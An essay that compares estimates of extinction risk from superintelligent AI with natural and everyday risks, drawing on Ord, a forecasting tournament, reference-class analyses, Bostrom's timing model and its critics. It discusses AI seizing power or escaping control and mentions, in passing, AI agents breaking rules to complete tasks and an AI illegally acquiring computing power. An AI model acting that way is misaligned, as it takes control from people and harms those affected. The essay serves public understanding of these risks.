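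Ord gets his 10% for AI by multiplying two judgements: a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. Someone who put each of these at 1% would get 1 in 10,000, which is Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes. So a person would have to strongly doubt both that such AI will be built and that it would be dangerous to rate its risk as low as that of supervolcanoes.

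Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, finds this surprisingly precise for such a speculative subject. A commenter on the post notes that rounding a perfect estimate to the nearest power of ten can alone put it off by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. But errors of this size wouldn't change the ranking. If the figure for AI were three times too high and the one for supervolcanoes three times too low, the estimated risk from AI would still be about 110 times as high.

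Aird also asks what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord mostly describes an AI that seizes power, but he also mentions a slow transfer of control to machines and deliberate misuse by people. If Ord's 10% estimate covers only a seizure of power, the total risk from AI is higher. Asteroid estimates don't have this problem, because everyone agrees on what an impact is.

Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024) reviewed how the risks had changed since his book. It gave no new numbers, because none of the risks had changed enough to alter such rounded figures. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen and the risk from climate change had fallen. On AI, he thought competition between companies had become more dangerous, but governments had taken notice, and language models had at least been trained on a great deal of writing about human values. He also thought that models trained on human writing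 might level off near human ability. That is less reassuring now that reinforcement learning has taken models well beyond their human examples in mathematics.

### The forecasting tournament and other estimates

Ord's table gives one person's judgement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. Forecasters can't be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, so on the long-range questions the institute rewarded them for predicting other participants' answers.

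AI as Normal Technology reports that superforecasters and AI experts gave widely varying estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. A quarter of superforecasters said 1% or more. A quarter of AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The more worried experts gave estimates at least a hundred times higher than those of the less worried superforecasters. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade others.

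Despite this disagreement, both groups' medians for AI are well above the risk from natural disasters. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the annual chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000. At that limit, the chance over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100 is about 0.009%. The superforecasters' median for AI is about 40 times as high, and the AI experts' is more than 300 times as high.

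In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so the experts' smaller errors are not clear evidence for their 3% estimate.

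Estimates from public figures vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, lists Elon Musk at about 20%, Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Some estimates are for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

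Yann LeCun also calls any number a wild guess but says that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is compatible with some of the worried estimates. If a large nuclear war has a 10% chance this century, LeCun's remark is true even if AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction. Ord gives nuclear war only 1 in 1,000 in his table because he counts only wars that permanently destroy humanity's prospects, which most nuclear wars probably wouldn't do. LeCun and Ord disagree only if LeCun means that kind of war.

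Hinton's remark describes the whole field fairly well. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources that estimated the probability of existential risks. Researchers used historical records and physical models for asteroids and eruptions, but every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion.

Having data doesn't guarantee agreement, however. Beard and his co-authors describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory flu research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

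The review also explains that surveys can give inconsistent answers because the median of experts' total risk estimates can differ from the product of their median estimates for each step. Suppose that three experts put the chance of building superintelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it then causes extinction at 50%, 20% and 10%, respectively. Their estimates of the total risk are 5%, 10% and 9%, with a median of 9%. The medians of the two steps are 50% and 20%, which multiply to 10%. The gap can be much larger with more steps or stronger disagreement.

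The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (RAND, 2024), required by a 2022 US law, covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, and rapid and severe climate change. Studying these dangers together doesn't put them on a common scale, but it helps officials see that some change much faster than others. Super-eruptions will be about as likely in 2035 as they are now, whereas the danger from AI depends on what companies build in the meantime.

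### Can past threats tell us anything about AI?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff looked for a better starting point than guesses. He collected several reference classes to which superhuman AI might belong and calculated how often cases in each class led to extinction or something comparable. The table shows his averages for the first fifty years.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
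|---|---|---|
| Known threats of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Other species, after a more capable species appears | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |

The known threats, which include asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological weapons, average 0.005%, or about 1 in 18,500. If superintelligence were typical of them, its risk would be far lower than either median in the tournament.

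But natural disasters contribute very little to the average. Bioterrorism alone accounts for about three-fifths of a simple average of the entries. Its entry is based on the assumption that attacks become rarer in a regular pattern as the death toll rises, and that this pattern extends to an attack that kills eight billion people. No bioterrorist attack has killed anywhere near that many people.

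The asteroid entry is also a hundred times too high. Freitas-Groff gives a yearly chance of 1 in 1.5 million for an impact by an asteroid more than 10 km wide, but Ord gave this as the chance per century. The entries for exploding stars seem to have the same error. Correcting all these entries lowers the simple average by only about 7%, because bioterrorism accounts for most of it.

Estimates of supervolcano risk vary widely. The supervolcano entry comes from a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who put the yearly chance of extinction or permanent collapse from a supervolcano at 3 in a billion. Ord's figure works out to about one in a million per year, more than 300 times as high. Ord thinks supervolcanoes are 100 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets, while Pamlin and Armstrong think asteroids are about four times as dangerous as supervolcanoes. A claim that AI is "worse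 than a supervolcano" therefore means little unless readers know whose estimate it uses.

Freitas-Groff compares superintelligence with these threats for two reasons. It is one of many things that people have argued could cause extinction, and killing every human is hard, whatever the cause. The second reason is better, and it should make people doubt very high estimates of the risk. But he included only threats whose danger someone could estimate from evidence, so superintelligence doesn't meet his own condition.

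He also thinks the class probably makes AI look too safe. An asteroid doesn't try to kill anyone, so people in a remote place might survive by luck, but a machine with goals could look for them. On the other hand, large asteroids have caused mass extinctions, and no machine has.

The class of intelligent species has a different problem, which is that the frequency varies by a factor of about 450 depending on which species are included. About half of all species of large land animals died out in the millennia after humans arrived, so the frequency is 50% if the class contains only humans. If it contains all eight species of great ape, the average is 6.25%, because the other seven haven't driven anything to extinction, as far as anyone knows. If it contains all 450 or so species of primate, the average is 0.11%.

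The figures for inventions depend on what people count as a separate invention. Freitas-Groff starts with a standard neutral assumption, which gives an estimate of 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1) after *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions. Counting seven such inventions gives about 6%, and counting eighty gives about 0.6%. Someone could get from seven to eighty by counting each type of nuclear weapon and each dangerous pathogen separately.

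The overall estimate also depends on which kind of mean is used to combine the classes. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. Freitas-Groff's overall average is about 4% with the arithmetic mean and 0.03% with the geometric mean. He reports a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 and recommends it only as a starting point.

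That range is too wide to settle how AI compares with a supervolcano, but it is evidence against extreme views. Freitas-Groff concludes that worry about AI isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, in which an enormous stake makes a vanishingly small probability seem important. Most of his classes also don't support a chance of extinction above 50%. They suggest that losing control is more likely than extinction. On average, they imply that AI would take control of 16% to 26% of the resources people now have. Losing control could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

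### The objection from physics, and a reply

Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class can serve as a yardstick for extinction from AI. They place predictions on a spectrum according to how well past cases guide them. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. The choice of data might change an estimate of car-accident risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. A country leaving the eurozone is harder to classify, because it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a change of currency. They think extinction from AI is much harder still. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution may offer insights, but they don't show whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

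Scientists have observed asteroid impacts and have reliable physics for them, so the contrast between asteroids and AI is fair for the chance of an impact. The contrast is weaker for the chance of extinction, which also depends on whether survivors could store food and rebuild. Ord says this is uncertain even for a 10 km asteroid.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a good track record can hide badly inflated estimates of small risks. They compare two forecasters, F, who always gives the true probability, and G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Luck on the other questions affects their scores far more than G's errors do, so it takes many forecasts to tell the two apart.

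The task can be easier than the example suggests. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would do. Larger errors are easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that really have a chance of one in a million, their forecasts imply that about three will happen and that there is only a 5% chance of none, yet almost certainly none will happen. A tournament about rare events could therefore expose people who inflate small probabilities in general, but it couldn't show that they inflate the probability of extinction from AI, because someone could be good at predicting rare floods and know nothing about superintelligence.

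Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons to suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who believe AI is powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. Both are good reasons for suspicion, but employees of AI companies have a financial reason to play down the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about scoring is less convincing. They infer that uncertain forecasters should report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens. But if a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the correct answer is the average, about 0.5%, which is close to the high end but not inflated.

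The product manager at Metaculus also replied that numbers are useful even when nobody can verify them. In one example, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. They also estimate the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, which the sceptic puts at 1% and the worried person at 80%. If such an attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of extinction rises to one in a thousand, while the worried person's rises only to 10.2% because they had expected the attack. With these estimates, readers can see why the same news would change the sceptic's mind far more than the worried person's.

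The sceptic's numbers in this example are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction afterwards is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. But the mistake supports the case for using numbers, because nobody could have noticed it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely" both times.

The reply also describes how Metaculus forecasters predicted the Russian invasion of Ukraine. They put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still confident that Russia wouldn't invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that forecasters can do well on an event without a clear reference class. But they could follow troop movements and learned the answer within weeks, so their success here is little evidence that they can predict extinction decades ahead.

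The disagreement is partly about how the numbers are used. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies or researchers using them, only to governments doing so without a justification. They compare that to acting on an unexplained 80% forecast that aliens will land within ten years. This is a good reason for governments to ask for arguments as well as probabilities, but not to treat the risk as zero, since nobody could justify that estimate either.

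### Can evidence bring the two sides together?

The February 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even people who reason perfectly can't expect to agree on the probability of extinction from AI. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives about the same value on the available evidence. The chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was canonical, but the essay argues that the chance of extinction from AI isn't, because rival theories have predicted the same events so far. By Bayes's rule, such evidence leaves the odds between those theories unchanged.

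It adds that some evidence can increase disagreement. Suppose an AI finds a large number of unknown security flaws. Someone who thinks of AI as an incoming asteroid, as in a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, sees a machine that people are less and less able to control, so they raise their estimate of the danger. Someone who thinks of it as risky surgery, as Nick Bostrom does, might see a warning that will make governments act in time, and so lower their estimate.

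An existential catastrophe can also be hard to define. It includes a *permanent* loss of humanity's prospects, but nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent after a limited time, because people might recover later. People will therefore disagree about which losses count. This is a bigger problem for collapse and loss of control than for extinction, which is much easier to define.

The argument about Bayes's rule is correct if the two theories predict the same events, but this is true only of very bare theories, such as "AI will kill everyone" and "AI won't". Most researchers have more detailed views about how AI systems behave. Suppose that under one theory, AI agents often break rules to complete their tasks, and incidents like the 2026 hacking of Hugging Face have a 60% chance of happening. Under a rival theory, the chance is 20%. The incidents then favour the first theory by three to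 one. Someone who was 50% confident in the first theory should move to 75%, and someone who was 1% confident should move to about 3%. These figures are invented, but they show how evidence can favour one theory about AI over another before any catastrophe happens.

People can often adjust a theory after an event so that it seems to have predicted it. To prevent this, the essay suggests that rivals agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on what seeing it would mean. Its example is an AI system that obtains $100 million worth of computing power illegally and without human help. Suppose the pessimistic theory gives this a 20% chance per year and the optimistic theory gives it 2%. Ten years without such an event would have a probability of about 11% under the pessimistic theory and 82% under the optimistic one, which would favour the optimistic theory by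 nearly eight to one. Someone who had given the pessimistic theory a 50% chance would lower that to about 12%, and someone who had given it 1% would lower that to about 0.1%.

These two people would still disagree. Bayes's rule divides both their odds by the same number, so the more worried person's odds remain 99 times the other's. But the gap between their probabilities would shrink from 49 percentage points to about 11, which might be small enough for them to support the same policies. The security example also becomes easier if people ask separately whether AI is getting harder to control and whether governments are responding, because they could agree that the answer to both is yes.

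The essay is right that the evidence so far hasn't produced agreement, and the tournament supports this. A follow-up study by the same institute found that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that extend beyond AI. But the claim that no available evidence can distinguish between the theories is too strong, because it holds only until people make their theories specific enough to test.

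### The asteroid as a reason to prepare

Some people who worry about AI use the asteroid in the opposite way from Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, and says nobody would call it too soon to start working on a solution. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark asked readers of *Time* to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an incoming asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He chose these numbers because half of the AI researchers who answered a survey question had given AI at least that chance.

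The survey is less clear than Tegmark's version suggests. The median answer to the question he used, about people failing to control AI, was 10%, but the median for another question, about extremely bad outcomes of any kind from advanced AI, was only 5%. The broader outcome should have been at least as likely as the narrower one. As Hinton says, such answers are closer to gut feelings than to measurements.

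Still, people act on small probabilities. The international asteroid network issued a warning about 2024 YR4 when its chance of hitting Earth was 1.2%, though at worst it could have destroyed a city. The median AI expert in the tournament gave human extinction a higher chance than that. Russell and Tegmark are right that neither an uncertain date nor a low probability is a good reason to do nothing.

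The analogy is weaker in other respects. Astronomers can see an incoming asteroid and calculate its path, but nobody can observe a machine that doesn't exist yet. If half of astronomers thought an asteroid had a 10% chance of killing everyone, further observations would probably settle most of the disagreement within months.

Superintelligence also differs from an asteroid in that the people it threatens would build it. This makes it easier to stop in one way, because people could choose not to build it, whereas no known method could deflect an asteroid 10 km wide, which has about a thousand times the mass of one 1 km wide. But it also makes superintelligence harder to stop, because companies can make money by developing it and countries may fear that a rival will get it first. Giving it up might also mean going without new medicines, whereas people would give up nothing by deflecting an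 asteroid.

Preparing for AI risk can even increase it, whereas searching for asteroids doesn't make an impact more likely. Some work on AI safety has made AI more useful and so encouraged companies to build more of it. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's preferences. The method later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

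The history of asteroid research is a better comparison for AI risk than an asteroid already heading for Earth. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make craters, and proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. The US Congress then supported a search for dangerous asteroids, although nobody knew of one on course to hit Earth.

That search was cheap and harmed nobody, so it was worth doing even for a very small risk. The same reasoning supports testing AI models, monitoring them and studying how to control them, even if the risk is only the 0.38% that superforecasters estimated. It gives less support to a ban on superintelligence, which would mean giving up much more if the danger turned out to be small. The case for a ban needs either a higher estimate of the risk or a strong argument that delaying the benefits would do little harm.

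If governments wait for an obvious warning from AI before they plan, they may have only a few months to agree on anything. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that people would unite against an asteroid they could see coming, but after the COVID-19 pandemic he concluded that this kind of unity lasts only a few months before people divide along the usual political lines.

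## Everyday causes of death as the comparison

Asteroids and supervolcanoes have killed hardly anyone in living memory, so most people judge a new danger against car crashes and illness instead. Multiplying a rare disaster's yearly chance by the share of people it would kill puts it on the same scale. If a large asteroid hits Earth once in 500,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity, each person's chance of dying in an impact is 1 in 2 million per year, or 1 in 25,000 over an 80-year life.

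The same arithmetic works for superintelligence if one accepts the forecasts. Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly chance is also each person's yearly chance of dying from it. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 1 in 21,000 per year. The median AI expert's estimate of 3% is about 1 in 2,600 per year.

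The everyday figures in this table come from data in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*.

| Cause of death | One person's chance per year |
|---|---|
| Extinction from AI (AI experts' median) | 1 in 2,600 |
| Flu, worldwide | 1 in 17,000 |
| Car crash, Massachusetts | 1 in 19,000 |
| Extinction from AI (superforecasters' median) | 1 in 21,000 |
| Carbon monoxide, Denmark | 1 in 51,000 |
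| Elephant attack, Nepal | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Asteroid impact in the example above | 1 in 2 million |
| Lightning, United States | 1 in 12 million |

AI is about as likely to kill someone as a car crash is in Massachusetts by the superforecasters' estimate, and more than seven times as likely by the AI experts' estimate. The everyday rows count actual deaths, while the AI rows are opinions that critics consider little better than guesses. Spreading the AI risk evenly over time is also misleading, because most of the danger would come after somebody builds a superintelligence. Still, ranking superintelligence far below everyday dangers means rejecting the superforecasters' estimate as well as the AI experts' higher one.

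### Seeing an impact and dying in one

The astronomer C. R. Nugent and seven colleagues wrote the asteroid paper to tell people how likely it is that an object more than 140 m wide will hit Earth in their lifetime. Six undergraduates ran the paper's simulation as a semester project, using JPL Horizons, NASA's orbit calculator, to follow five million simulated objects for 150 years each. Three hit Earth, so each object's chance of impact was 3 ÷ (5 million × 150), or 4 in a billion per year. The team multiplied this by 22,800, its estimate of how many real objects of this size exist, to get an estimate of one impact every 11,000 years. Astronomers had found 10,502 of these objects, probably about 46%.

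Over an average life of 71 years, the chance of an impact somewhere on Earth is about 1 in 155. An American's chance of being hit by lightning in the same time is about 1 in 16,000. The team concludes that the impact is more likely. This is true but easy to misread, because it compares an impact anywhere on Earth with a lightning strike on one particular person, and lightning strikes about 277 Americans every year.

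The ranking reverses if people ask what is likely to kill them. Even if every such impact killed a million people, each person's risk would be only about 1 in 90 million per year, an eighth of the risk from lightning. People make the same mistake about superintelligence when they treat a high chance of living to see it as a high chance of dying from it. A forecast of when it will arrive gives only the chance of living to see it.

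### What an average hides

Nugent's team chose not to give impacts a single average death toll. An object 150 m wide that falls in the ocean may kill nobody, while one 10 km wide could cause a mass extinction. Small impacts are so much more common than large ones that the typical impact is a poor guide to the danger. On the figures above, about one impact in 45 is large enough to kill a quarter of humanity. Even if each of the other 44 killed a million people, their combined toll would be 44 million, compared with two billion for the large one.

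A personal risk of 1 in 2 million per year could also come from a danger that kills about 4,000 people every year or from one that kills two billion people once in 500,000 years. Both average the same number of deaths per year. In the first case, families, hospitals and governments keep working, and as many people are born within an hour as the danger kills in a year. In the second, many of the survivors would die too, because the people who grew their food and ran their power stations would be gone.

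A danger that killed everyone once in two million years would also carry the same personal risk, but it would leave nobody to have children. Personal risk includes only the people who die, so it leaves out those who would otherwise have lived later. Most of the argument about whether to build superintelligence soon depends on how much weight those future people deserve.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

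Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that ordinary deaths are a reason to build superintelligence, which might cure all diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so the average person has about a 1 in 130 chance of dying each year, and everyone now alive will die eventually. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during surgery but will certainly die without it. Some critics compare it to Russian roulette instead.

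His paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He left the interests of future generations for later work. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, had already noted that concern for people now alive favours haste.

Suppose someone has 40 years left, but would have 400 if superintelligence went well. If the chance that it kills them at once is *x*, building it gives them (1 − *x*) × 400 years on average. This equals 40 when *x* is 90%. So a person who cares only about the expected number of years should accept any risk below 90%.

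Bostrom's own figure is 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Using it raises the limit to 97%. The next table shows how the limit changes under other assumptions. The first two rows are Bostrom's, and the others follow from his formulas.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable chance of death |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years if it goes well | 97% |
| Only 60 years if it goes well | 33% |
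| 1,400 years, with each year ahead counting 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| The same, but life is also twice as good | 72% |
| 1,400 years, but only a 1% chance of getting them even if nobody dies | 25% |

At a discount rate of 3% per year, a year of life a century from now counts for a twentieth of a year today, so most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing. The 97% therefore depends on valuing a person's thousandth year of life as much as their next one, which few people do.

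Many people also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, but he allows for only mild aversion to such risks. In a set of slides, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how large a one-time chance of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% per year. On a common assumption about how much people value extra income, the answer is 33%. If people are more averse to risk, it falls to 2% or less, because extra consumption adds little to the lives of those who are already rich. But if AI also halved death rates, even these more cautious people would accept about 25%. In Bostrom's simplest model, halving death rates doubles life expectancy and would justify a risk of 50%. Longer life therefore accounts for most of the acceptable risk in both calculations, though caution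 can still halve that risk.

### How long to wait for safety

People can also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes each year. Suppose the risk of launching now is 20%, and a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, or 2 percentage points. Waiting that year would cost 2.5% of people their chance of a much longer life. Since that chance is only 80%, the average loss is also 2 points, and waiting gains nothing. Bostrom's exact rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to

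(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. In this example the rule gives about 19%. If the risk started at 50%, people should wait about nine years.

Under this rule, if research removed only 1% of the risk each year, people should launch even at a 69% risk of extinction, because waiting would lower the risk so little. Discounting reverses some of these results. For example, with a starting risk of 50% and the same slow research, a 3% discount rate changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

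The best launch date also differs between people. By Bostrom's rule, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with eight years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to 54%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it falls to 13%. If the risk started at 60%, the first person would wait one year and the second more than 14. Bostrom adds that people who are sick or poor have less to lose, so giving them priority would mean launching sooner.

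He thinks researchers will learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study. In one scenario, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% per year for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, and about half the risk remains at launch. He therefore recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing before using it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Tests would also help, but only if whoever runs the project is willing to delay when the system fails them.

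Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire. It might come too early, drive the work into secret military projects, or become a permanent ban. Better chips might also accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden when it resumed. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Consent, and people not yet born

Patients agree to their own operations, and a failed operation kills only the patient, whereas superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to the risk. In the replies to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the analysis assumes the decision is made by a planner who adds up healthy years. The analysis leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand.

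Bostrom answers that working out the trade-offs can inform a decision, whoever makes it. He also expects the actual decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't justify the comparison with surgery. If the public is the patient, most of the people polled want to delay the operation. In the US poll mentioned earlier, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

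Another reply is that average life expectancy leaves out important differences between outcomes. Killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would give the same life expectancy as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost nobody would agree to the first plan, yet the second is worse for future generations, because it probably leaves no one to have children. Bostrom responds that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. This is a fair reading of the paper, but it means the 97% figure should carry very little weight in a decision.

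Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argues against the person-affecting view itself. He says that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Bostrom replies that the view is one part of a fuller morality, and that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. Habryka answers that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction.

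Evidence is mixed on whether people think human extinction would be uniquely bad. One of the replies cites a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked in the plainest way did not think so, but that most people did when told that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future.

The best delay in Bostrom's model is much longer if people care even a little about later generations. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years.

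Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer still. Deaths from old age would no longer count against waiting, since new people replace the dead, but something else might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that were 0.1% per year, an invented figure, the best plan would be to launch when the risk from launching fell to about 1%, after 29 years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, studied this kind of trade-off and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent. He also warned that it would be rational for selfish people to accept more risk than that, which is a reason to worry about who decides.

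Several people who replied suggest other ways to live longer, such as medicine that slows ageing or preserving brains until someone can revive them. Bostrom agrees that these would justify a longer wait, but notes that progress on ageing has been slow and that few people choose preservation. If ordinary death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause in his 50% scenario would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Others point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which would be worse than death. Bostrom's model leaves out such outcomes.

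Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable of the "Asteroid of Immortality" compares superintelligence to an incoming asteroid instead of an operation. The difference matters because surgeons know how often an operation works, and an asteroid isn't expected to cure anyone. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that spares people will also give them very long lives. If such a superintelligence had only a 1% chance of doing so, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 25% (last row of the table). The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so on Bostrom's reasoning he would gain more from haste than most people alive.

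### What avoiding the risk is worth

Economists have a standard way to put a dollar value on small risks of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 to take a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. American officials value a life at about this much when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger comes within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year to reduce it. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

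How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, since even a huge risk doesn't justify paying for measures that do nothing. Jones's fuller model takes this into account and still supports spending at least 1% of GDP per year in most cases, without counting future generations. One percent of American GDP is now more than $300 billion, about two-fifths of what Furman estimates the country spends each year on data centres.

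The method gives sensible answers for known dangers. For the asteroid risk of 1 in 2 million per year, it would justify spending up to $5 per person per year, and less now that astronomers have found most of the large asteroids. NASA's DART mission, which tested how to deflect an asteroid, cost about $1 per American in total. For the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, the method gives $38,000 per person, or about $490 per year until 2100, which is roughly half a percent of American GDP.

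These figures are only as reliable as the risk estimates. The $10 million value also comes from much smaller risks, and people can't pay more than they have, so it may not hold for a risk of several percent. But the calculation is a reason not to put everyday dangers first just because they are certain. People already pay to avoid chances of death much smaller than 0.38%.

### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

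Some critics also complain that dramatic talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. They then rated how worried they were about various risks.

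The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, people were more concerned about present harms than about extinction. Emma Hoes concludes in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to the public. It is weaker evidence about governments and newspapers, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can debate two bills in the same week. Reading a few headlines is also different from years of heavy coverage. To test the complaint fully, researchers would have to check whether governments spent less and passed fewer laws on present harms as officials gave more time to superintelligence.

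Talking about present harms may even be the better way to interest people in AI risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. These results concern persuasion and don't show which danger is larger.
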